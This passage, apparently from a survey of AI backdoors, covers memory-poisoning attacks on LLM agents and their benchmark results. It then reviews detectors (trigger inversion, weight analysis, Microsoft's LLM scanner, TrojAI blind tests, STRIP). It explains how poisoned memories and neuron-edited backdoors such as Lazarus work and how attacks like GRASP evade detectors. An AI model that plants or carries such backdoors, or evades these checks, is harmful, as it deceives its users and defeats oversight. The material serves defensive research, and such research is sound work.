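| Six earlier memories, 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six earlier memories, 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six earlier memories, 10 | 38% | 27% |

Each cell gives the share of attacks that returned the wrong patient's data. When the agent retrieved only three memories, having six ordinary memories in the store was enough to defeat most attacks. More attacks succeeded as the agent retrieved more memories, but ten is enough to include all six ordinary memories and all four attack entries.

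The test covered only one pair of patients and two small models. The agent also retrieved memories by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. This favours the legitimate memories, because a question about one patient is closer in spelling to other questions about that patient than to a poisoned entry containing two patient numbers.

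The number of memories similar to the query affects how hard a store is to attack more than the store's total size does. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital store with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but most of those records would not resemble the clinician's question, so they would not compete with the poisoned entry.

The researchers also tried giving each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

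### Memories rewritten before storage

AgentPoison and MINJA are designed for systems that store text more or less as it arrives. Many newer systems instead have a language model pick out the important facts, rewrite them and store each one separately. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this defeats AgentPoison because the system may discard the trigger as noise, store it in a different entry from the malicious claim, or reword it so that later queries no longer match.

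Their own attack, also called MemPoison, joins the trigger and the claim in one statement whose parts depend on each other, so the system is more likely to keep them together. The trigger resembles a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. As in AgentPoison, the search keeps triggered texts close together and away from ordinary memories. For the second goal it uses the loss

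max(0, δ − distance to an ordinary cluster),

which falls to zero once the distance reaches a margin δ.

Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 ordinary memories and usually one poisoned entry. The table shows end-to-end success averaged over the three agents. The first column is for a store that keeps text unchanged, and the others are for three systems that rewrite it.

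| Attack | Unchanged text | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 55% | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| MINJA | 27% | 18% | 2% | 7% |
| MemPoison | 95% | 90% | 80% | 93% |

The older attacks were at a disadvantage here. AgentPoison assumes the attacker has direct access to the store, but Wang and colleagues required it to work through conversation. Still, MINJA's 27% with unchanged text supports the earlier finding that MINJA does much worse in a store already in use.

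An attack can have a high write rate and still fail. In a control without a trigger, the systems stored the malicious claim at least 87% of the time but never retrieved it as the top result for any test query. With the trigger placed next to the claim, Mem0 kept both in about half of the attempts, but the attack still never succeeded.

The agent retrieved MemPoison's entry over 95% of the time even with 7,000 ordinary memories in the store. This is consistent with the MINJA re-test, because MemPoison's trigger moves the query away from ordinary memories, so adding more of them makes little difference, whereas a MINJA entry has to compete with every similar question. But MemPoison's trigger must appear in the later query. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, which the attacker would also have to arrange.

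Checking entries individually as the system writes them may not be enough either. In a separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), filters that did this let in records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or later encountered a trigger.

### What BackdoorAgent's persistence figures measure

Each of these attacks was tested on its own agent and with its own measure of success, so several groups have built benchmarks to compare them. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. They grouped the attacks by whether the target was the agent's planning, memory or tools.

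The paper's summary uses "trigger persistence" for what are average attack success rates on GPT models, which were 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. These figures match the averages of the published success rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on coding, question answering and driving, and they don't measure how long a trigger lasted. The planning figure comes from one attack, the memory figure from three and the tool figure from two, so the ranking may reflect the choice of attacks. DeepSeek models were slightly more vulnerable to tool attacks than to memory attacks.

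The memory figure is also for a poisoning rate of 20%. It falls to 53.06% at a rate of 10% and rises to 97.72% at 50%. AgentPoison poisoned less than 0.3% of each store in its own experiments.

Attack success rates on the driving task varied widely between models. AgentPoison made the agent misbehave in 31% of triggered cases with Qwen3-235B, 39% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 95% with GPT-5 mini. A planning attack called BadChain succeeded in 14% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Models that did better on clean driving tasks weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 mini completed 58% of these tasks and Qwen3-235B 50%, but AgentPoison succeeded about three times as often with GPT-5 mini.

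### MPBench and the cost of remembering freely

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in which the attacker can only alter content that the agent reads. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model for both. Their "attack success rate" measures only how often the attack wrote an entry to memory. A second rate measures the share of those entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

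On average, 67% of attacks on Hermes wrote their entry to memory, and 65% of written entries took effect. For OpenClaw, the averages were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw, a much wider relative gap than the one between their write rates. On OpenClaw, an attack that waits for the user to say something like "yes" before issuing its instruction wrote its entry 68% of the time, compared with 18% for a direct instruction. But entries from the direct instruction took effect more often, so the two attacks had similar overall success rates of 9% and 8%.

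Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to design. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. These features help Hermes remember useful facts, but they also help the attacker. The best of four existing prompt-injection detectors caught 68% of the attacks. However, the tests used only one language model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers put the altered text directly into the prompt, labeled as outside data.

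### Persistence and propagation in MemoryDojo

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests different memory systems against the same kind of attack. It gives agents long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session, and adds malicious text to one tool result, usually in the first task. The agent then continues with the remaining tasks. The first three columns below come from runs with one type of task and attack text refined for each memory system. The runs in the last two columns mixed task types, with about 48 ordinary conversations already in memory. All runs used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

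| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Tasks affected, long history | Runs affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

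Four of the five systems stored the poison in more than 95% of runs under both conditions, so the large differences arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, may keep the whole text of a session but returns only short facts extracted from it, which can omit the malicious instruction. Retrieving the poison doesn't guarantee an effect either. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of later tasks, but only 0.3% of later tasks were affected.

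With a long history, the poison in Memora affected only about one task in 19, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task. If every task carried the same independent risk, about 59% of runs would have had one, so the affected tasks were concentrated in certain runs. The concentration was stronger in Letta's runs without a history. Half of those runs were affected, and in the affected runs the agent obeyed the poison in most later tasks, probably because Letta always keeps some of its memory in the agent's context.

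A history of ordinary conversations weakened the attack on every system, as six ordinary memories had weakened MINJA. Mixing the types of task also weakened it, but explained only part of the drop. With mixed tasks, Letta retrieved the poison in 55.7% of later tasks without the history and 7.9% with it. Four of the five systems remained vulnerable.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves an entry from the session where the poison arrived, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that also contains the poison. Propagation can happen when the agent obeys the malicious instruction and the system then saves a record of that session. Of the A-Mem sessions in which the agent retrieved the poison, 37% involved only original entries, 13% only later ones and 50% both. Deleting only the original entries would therefore leave many copies behind.

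### Whether a poisoned memory needs an exact trigger to be a backdoor

A particular phrase triggers AgentPoison and MemPoison, while an ordinary request on the right subject is enough to trigger MINJA and sleeper memory poisoning. Researchers disagree on whether attacks of the second kind are backdoors.

In the strict usage, a memory attack without a trigger is not a backdoor. Feng and colleagues define a backdoor as hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a specific trigger is present, and Wang and colleagues describe some other memory attacks as "trigger-free". The strict usage keeps measurement simple, because a tester can run the same queries with and without the trigger phrase and report attack success rate and clean accuracy, as for an image classifier.

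The broader usage treats the subject of the request as the trigger. Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack a sleeper, and Matsuoka tests only whether a planted rule survives after the current context is cleared. Their results support this usage, because the assistants retrieved action memories for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. However, the boundary of such a trigger is less clear. Users will activate the memory by chance, and the measured success rate depends on which requests the tester counts as related.

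Under the broader usage, even an entry that the agent loads in every session can be a backdoor if it affects only certain tasks, such as paying invoices. A defender who searches for unusual phrases might find an AgentPoison trigger, but a false memory about how a user pays invoices may contain only everyday words, so someone has to check whether it is true to catch it.

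## Detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model

A person can read the entries in an agent's memory store, but a backdoor in a network's weights exists only as a pattern in millions of numbers, so finding it takes other methods. Before deploying the model, a user can search its training data for poisoned examples, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's responses, look for statistical anomalies in the weights, or compare the weights with an earlier copy. The user's options depend largely on what the supplier provides.

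### Searching the training data

Two methods from 2018 exploit a side effect of poisoning. A backdoored network may label both real trucks and cats bearing the trigger as "truck", but it relies on different features for each. The two kinds of image therefore produce different activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and record the activations r of a late layer for every image with the same label. They subtract the average, r̄, and find the direction v along which the activations vary most. Each image then gets the score

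((r − r̄) · v)².

They remove the highest-scoring images from each class and retrain the network on the rest.

For example, a class might contain 5,500 images, 500 of which carry the trigger. If clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and the trigger moves an activation 5 units in one of them, the variance in that direction rises to about 3.1, so v points along it. Poisoned images then score about 22 on average and clean ones about 1.2. With only 5 poisoned images among 5,005, the variance rises to 1.025, which is hard to tell from chance differences between directions. The method therefore weakens as the poisoning rate falls.

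Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2018, also examines the data one label at a time. It compresses the activations to a few dimensions and uses a standard algorithm to split each class into two groups. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while the class in the example would split into 5,000 and 500. The algorithm always returns two groups, so someone has to judge whether the split is a sign of poisoning. A clean class could also produce a small, separate group if it contained a few fire engines among ordinary trucks.

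Both methods need the training data, which publishers of downloadable models rarely supply. An attacker who supplies the data with the model can leave out the poisoned part.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion needs only the model and some clean inputs. Making a clean network label every image a truck usually requires changing a large part of each image, but a small change is enough if the network has a patch backdoor with "truck" as its target label. Many later versions of the method build on Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019).

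Neural Cleanse looks for that change by replacing part of an image x with a pattern Δ. A mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each possible target label z, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), z) over clean images + λ × sum of the mask's values.

The first term is small when the altered images get the label z, and the second penalises large masks. The program adjusts λ during the search to keep the mask small while nearly all the images still get that label.

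A ten-class model yields ten masks. Suppose nine have sizes of 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 106 and 108, and the tenth has a size of 20. The outlier test works as follows:

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The median distance from that value is 4.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation, and gives 5.93.
4. The small mask's anomaly score is (99.5 − 20)/5.93, or 13.4.

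The usual threshold is 2, so the program flags the model and reports the tenth mask and pattern as its estimate of the trigger. The next most extreme mask, at 108, scores only 1.4. The score uses medians because an outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation. With the mean and standard deviation, the tenth mask would score only 2.8.

The result also depends on the other classes' masks. If the nine larger masks were spread evenly from 40 to 160, the same mask of 20 would score 1.3 and pass. BadBone's models also passed the test. A model with a backdoor for every class could have ten small masks and no outlier.

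The search assumes a small trigger that looks the same on every image. A colour filter doesn't fit this assumption because it changes the whole picture, so its mask is large. Triggers that work on only one class lengthen the search, because a ten-class model has 90 pairs of true and target labels to check. Object detectors take even longer, since each image contains many possible boxes. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) state that several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector. ODSCAN, a method built for object detectors, took a few hundred seconds. It starts with the most suspicious pairs of classes and soon drops the boxes that show little response.

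A program searching for an image trigger can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether the output moves towards the target. It can't adjust text in the same way, because no word lies halfway between "cup" and "plate". One method, DBS, gets around this by starting from a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the mixture towards a single token. BAIT, another method from the programme, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the output. If the model has learned a fixed malicious sentence, the right first token makes the rest follow with unusually high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT can't work if the backdoor produces a different output each time.

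### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model. A simple version examines the final layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger can make the model classify any image as a truck, the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and it tends to accumulate extra positive weight. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the row sums range from 9 to 11 for nine of them but the truck row's sum is 16. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives (16 − 11)/(16 − 9) = 0.71. This is above the usual cut-off for ten values, about 0.47, so the truck row counts as an outlier.

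More general versions compute many summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values (which describe the structure of a table of weights), and then train a classifier on models labelled clean or backdoored. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

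A network's neurons can be in any order without affecting what it computes, so the seventeenth weight in one model may have nothing to do with the seventeenth in another. One TrojAI team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by value. Sorting raised the detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks trained from scratch to read digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign models. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on a set of ResNets from one TrojAI image round. Fine-tuning usually starts from a shared model and keeps the neurons in the same order, so sorting can discard useful information.

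The method's main advantage is speed. One team's software checked a round of simulated agents in about ten minutes, although a round of object detectors took it 34 hours. But a high score is weaker evidence than a reconstructed trigger, which a user can paste onto new images and test. Larger models also leave more room to hide a backdoor in many small changes. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, though they caution that differences between architectures may explain part of the drop.

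### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then collects character strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into short sequences and puts each sequence in front of a few simple questions. A loss ranks the candidates:

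L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence.

Here γ, δ and ζ are weights for three signals:

- Attention measures how strongly the tokens of the question draw on the candidate. With a real trigger this is low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply.
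- Divergence is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's answers. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

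The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 copies of a small Qwen model. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

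These rates cover few backdoors, because the 41 models share one trigger and one target sentence. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step used a similarity score for fixed sentences and a vulnerability checker for code. A user looking for another behaviour would have to supply a suitable test.

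The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that users reach only through an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints" to identify a model, and that the researchers haven't tried it on multimodal models. This untested group includes the driving and robot models in the earlier experiments, which take camera images as well as text.

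Triggers based on meaning are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that models leak their poisoning data, using a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise. One of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used simple sampling, without the scanner's 510 settings or its later steps. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and needed only to find the trigger, an advantage a real defender would lack. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

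### Lazarus and the original weights

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras*, which describes Lazarus, an attack that leaves no poisoned training data to leak. Large networks contain dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to ordinary predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few of them so that they stay inactive on normal input but steer the model towards a chosen command when the trigger appears. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

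Researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model for operating computers, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in no untriggered sessions. An edited 27-billion-parameter model predicted it in 51.0% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the model predicts each next token but doesn't act on its predictions. On a benchmark of 88 computer tasks, the larger model completed 41 before editing and 37 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

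Zeng and colleagues then asked two AI models to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, without the original weights for comparison. Each inspection had a two-hour limit. The percentages in each pair of columns exclude inspections that ended without a verdict.

| Inspector | Edited models: judged edited | Edited models: judged clean | Clean models: judged edited | Clean models: judged clean |
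|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Astra almost never labeled a clean model as either edited or clean. Opus did label clean models as clean, but it also gave that label to 47 of the 114 edited models.

A separate detector combined five measures of how unusual a model's oddest neurons are. It caught 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and the training and test sets came from the same pool, so the test was easier than detecting a different edit or checking an unfamiliar model. Even at the reported rates, the detector would be hard to use for screening. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, screening 1,000 models would produce about 97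 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told the author of Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. This is an expert judgement and not a measured result, since both detection experiments worked without the originals. But the reasoning is sound. Without the original, an inspector can only ask whether a neuron looks strange beside its neighbours, and clean models have strange neurons too. With the original, the inspector can compute for each neuron

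d = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖.

If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, d, the change in a neuron's weights, should be zero for every neuron, and a checksum will show whether the claim is true. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, most neurons will have changed a little. Suppose fine-tuning gives 12,000 neurons a d of about 0.01, and an attacker has rewritten seven so that their d is about 1. The layer's average d rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0106, but a neuron-by-neuron list shows seven values about 100 times larger than the rest.

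TrojAI's results give some direct evidence that a reference model helps. One team ran the same weight classifier with and without subtracting a reference model's weights. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on models that answer questions and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object detectors. It made no difference for simulated agents, and it didn't help on a harder set of object detectors, where the AUC was 0.55 without it and 0.52 with it.

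Comparing a model with its original will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. A user who adapts a BadBone model and compares it with the published release will find only their own changes. A digital signature has the same limit. Zeng and colleagues note that it shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the file is safe.

A user without access to the weights can still look for a backdoor by comparing the model's outputs with those of its base model. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this for poisoning in which the trigger is a whole task, such as writing verse, so there is no trigger word to search for. Their program gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned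 model's answers and never appear in the base model's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, the program reports poisoning.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models and found it effective in a range of settings, with few false alarms. Success depended on the strength of the attack, as the threshold implies. A phrase that appears in 40% of answers, for example, would not be flagged. The program also works only if the poisoned task is on its list. Access to the models' internal states did not improve its ability to locate the task.

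### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested a detector on models they had chosen or built themselves. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme, in which it paid several teams to build detectors and a separate group that included NIST built the models to test them on. This group trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into rounds by task. For each round, it published some labelled models for practice and withheld others for the test. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the withheld models by hand.

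The backdoors grew more varied over time. In the image rounds, some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. In object detection, a patch could make the detector miss an object or misplace its bounding box. One simulated vehicle drove towards an obstacle when other objects were on both sides of it or followed it, much as in the two-car manoeuvre described earlier. The largest language models had 9 billion parameters.

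The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in 14 of the rounds.

| Round | Withheld test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
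| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Agents crossing lava, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Agents, random lava, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
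| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The trigger-inversion scores for object detection match the official leaderboard, which used withheld models, but the TrojAI report doesn't say which models most of the weight-analysis scores come from, so those scores may overstate how well weight analysis works. The report also classifies some methods loosely. It lists the perfect scores on agents under trigger inversion, but they come from a method that measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on each part of its view, and its designers say that it doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

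With those reservations, weight analysis did very well on small networks such as malware classifiers and agents in simple grids. Trigger inversion performed better on the second set of object detectors. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

A detector with an AUC of 0.93 still makes many errors. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, it finds about 67% of backdoored models when it falsely flags 5% of clean ones, and about 41% when it falsely flags only 1%.

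The perfect score on language models calls for particular caution, because a detector that misjudged one model in ten would still get all 12 right 28% of the time. The backdoors in that round were also unusually easy to find. Each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and the models would often complete the whole phrase after seeing its first word. The test group later trained models to answer correctly and then add an advertisement, worded differently each time. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because the models accept too many possible inputs and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

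One round tested memory directly with a task called Colorful Memory, in which an agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. The trigger is a pattern of colours on the walls. The pattern is out of view by the time the agent chooses, so the backdoor works only if the agent remembers it, as in the LSTM experiment on the grid with holes. The test group expected the recurrent networks to be harder to check. The chapters on trigger inversion and weight analysis give no score for this round, so they don't show how well either method finds backdoors that act through recurrent state.

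### Overfitting and poor transfer

A detector overfits when it learns quirks of the models it trained on instead of signs of a backdoor. Repeated testing can cause the same problem even when the test models stay secret. Teams could submit detectors to NIST about twice a day and see their scores. A team that submitted random guesses for three months would expect its best AUC on the first round's 100 models to be about 0.66, even though random guessing averages 0.5. NIST kept a third set of models in reserve to check for this.

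The two object-detection rounds show how much a detector can depend on familiar models. In the first round, which used two network designs and a single dataset, the weight classifier that subtracted a reference model scored 0.96. In the second, which used several datasets and designs, the same method scored 0.52, little better than chance. ODSCAN, which searches each model for a trigger, scored 0.95 in the first round and 0.93 in the second.

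The number of practice models can matter too. The March 2021 sentiment round provided 1,656 practice models, and the April round provided 48. Between the two rounds, the score of a trigger-inversion team from Indiana University fell from 0.95 to 0.79, while a team led by Purdue University scored 0.94 both times. The rounds may have differed in other ways, so the number of practice models may not explain the whole drop. TopoTrigger, an image scanner whose last stage is a trained classifier, became about ten percentage points more accurate in its designers' tests for every tenfold increase in training models.

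Moving a detector from images to text usually meant rebuilding much of it, even when the basic idea stayed the same. In the ODSCAN paper, six image scanners adapted to object detection reached an average accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for ODSCAN. By contrast, the method for agents needed no adjustment to reach an AUC of 0.98 on the randomised lava grid after training on the fixed one, though the two environments are similar.

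### How detectors fare outside their designers' tests

"Neural Cleanse" (2019) reported that its method flagged all six of its backdoored image models and none of the clean ones. In TrojAI's first image round, which was a blind test, the best score was 0.91, from a later and more elaborate method. The two results use different measures, but detection in the blind test was imperfect, unlike in the earlier one.

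BAIT, a recent backdoor detector, had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which its designers had fine-tuned themselves. It scored 1.00 on TrojAI's 12 withheld models. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran it on their own backdoored models alongside ICLScan, another recent detector.

| Backdoored model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
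| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rivals did worse than their designers had reported. BAIT's 77% detection rate and its 0.98 AUC don't strictly contradict each other, because a detection rate depends on where the user sets the threshold and an AUC doesn't. BAIT's percentages also fit groups of 7 and 13 models, while the paper lists 6 and 12, so the columns may not cover quite the same models. Microsoft's scanner may also have had an advantage in this comparison because it was tested in its own paper, as BAIT had been earlier.

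TrojAI's blind test scores therefore deserve more weight than those a detector's designer reports. But although the competitors didn't know which withheld models had backdoors, they usually had labelled examples made by the same process. A real attacker supplies no such examples and can choose a method that evades known detectors. One TrojAI team showed this with GRASP, a way of training a backdoor that defeated gradient-based trigger inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

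### Natural backdoors

Some of the detectors' false alarms point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, the model may learn to take grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop such natural backdoors.

Natural triggers are a particular problem for trigger inversion, because a small natural feature that turns one class into another can produce the same small mask as a planted patch. Ex-Ray, a filter, tries to separate the two by comparing the features that distinguish the classes with the features that the trigger changes. Suppose a face recogniser distinguishes Alex from Brian only by the nose. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two men, also swap the labels. It then does the same for plain pictures of Alex and pictures of Alex with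 the suspected trigger. If both sets involve mostly the nose, the trigger is probably natural. If the second set involves something unrelated, such as a yellow square, someone probably planted the trigger.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of two scanners, Neural Cleanse by 25% and ABS by 17–41%. But an attacker could presumably evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class, as the first BadCLIP attack does for other reasons.

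The TrojAI test group tried to keep natural backdoors out of its models by training them to resist adversarial examples where it reasonably could and by setting a minimum accuracy for release. Ordinary models often have neither safeguard, so a detector may raise more false alarms on them than it did on the TrojAI models.

For object detectors, attack success alone doesn't separate planted backdoors from natural ones. ODSCAN reports patches that fooled clean models more than half the time, while many of the triggers it reconstructed from backdoored models worked only 50% to 70% of the time. It needed a second measure, the model's confidence in each box, to tell the two apart. A stranger with the right patch could still fool a model that has a natural backdoor, but finding one gives the user no reason to suspect the supplier.

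## Detecting a backdoor while the system runs

Users can monitor a model while it runs, even if they couldn't inspect it beforehand or their inspection found nothing. Monitoring has an advantage over trigger inversion, which has to search for an unknown trigger, because during an attack the trigger is usually present in the input. A monitor can test each input, compare actions with normal behaviour, or screen what an agent writes to and reads from memory. It must do this quickly enough to stop the harmful action, and with few enough false alarms that people don't switch it off.

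### Blending each input with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that researchers still use as a baseline. The test blends the incoming image separately with each of N randomly chosen clean images and gives the blends to the classifier. If the incoming image is an ordinary dog, blends with a ship, a frog and a truck should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the image carries a trigger for "truck", the classifier may label every blend a truck with near certainty.

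Write yₙᵢ for the probability that the classifier gives to class i on blend n. STRIP computes the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

A blend contributes 1 bit to the average, H, if the classifier splits its prediction evenly between two classes, and 0.08 bits if it assigns 99% probability to truck and 1% to ship. STRIP flags the image when H falls below a boundary, which the user sets using only clean images. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a boundary of 0.28 bits flagged about 1% of them.

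At that false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs. The paper's summary gives an overall miss rate below 1%, but STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits when the trigger was a small square. It also caught a faint cartoon covering the whole image, a kind of trigger that can evade Neural Cleanse.

STRIP relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. When Gao and colleagues built a trigger that worked on only seven of the ten classes, they concluded that STRIP would probably miss it unless the user already had triggered examples. A trigger computed for one particular picture should also be hard for STRIP to detect, because blending changes the picture.

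Speed is less of an obstacle for small networks. Ten blends increased the time a traffic-sign classifier needed for one image from 4.6 to 10.7 milliseconds, while a camera running at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame.

### Object detectors and robot models

An object detector outputs many boxes, and a backdoor may create a false object or hide a real one. A hidden object leaves no box to test. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that handles both cases using only the detector's outputs. TRACE first blends different backgrounds faintly into the image. The detector's confidence in a real object changes with the background, whereas its confidence in a false one hardly changes. TRACE then pastes a stop sign at many positions. On a clean image the detector finds the sign almost anywhere, but its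 confidence in the sign drops near a trigger that hides objects. When the sign covers the trigger, the hidden objects can reappear.

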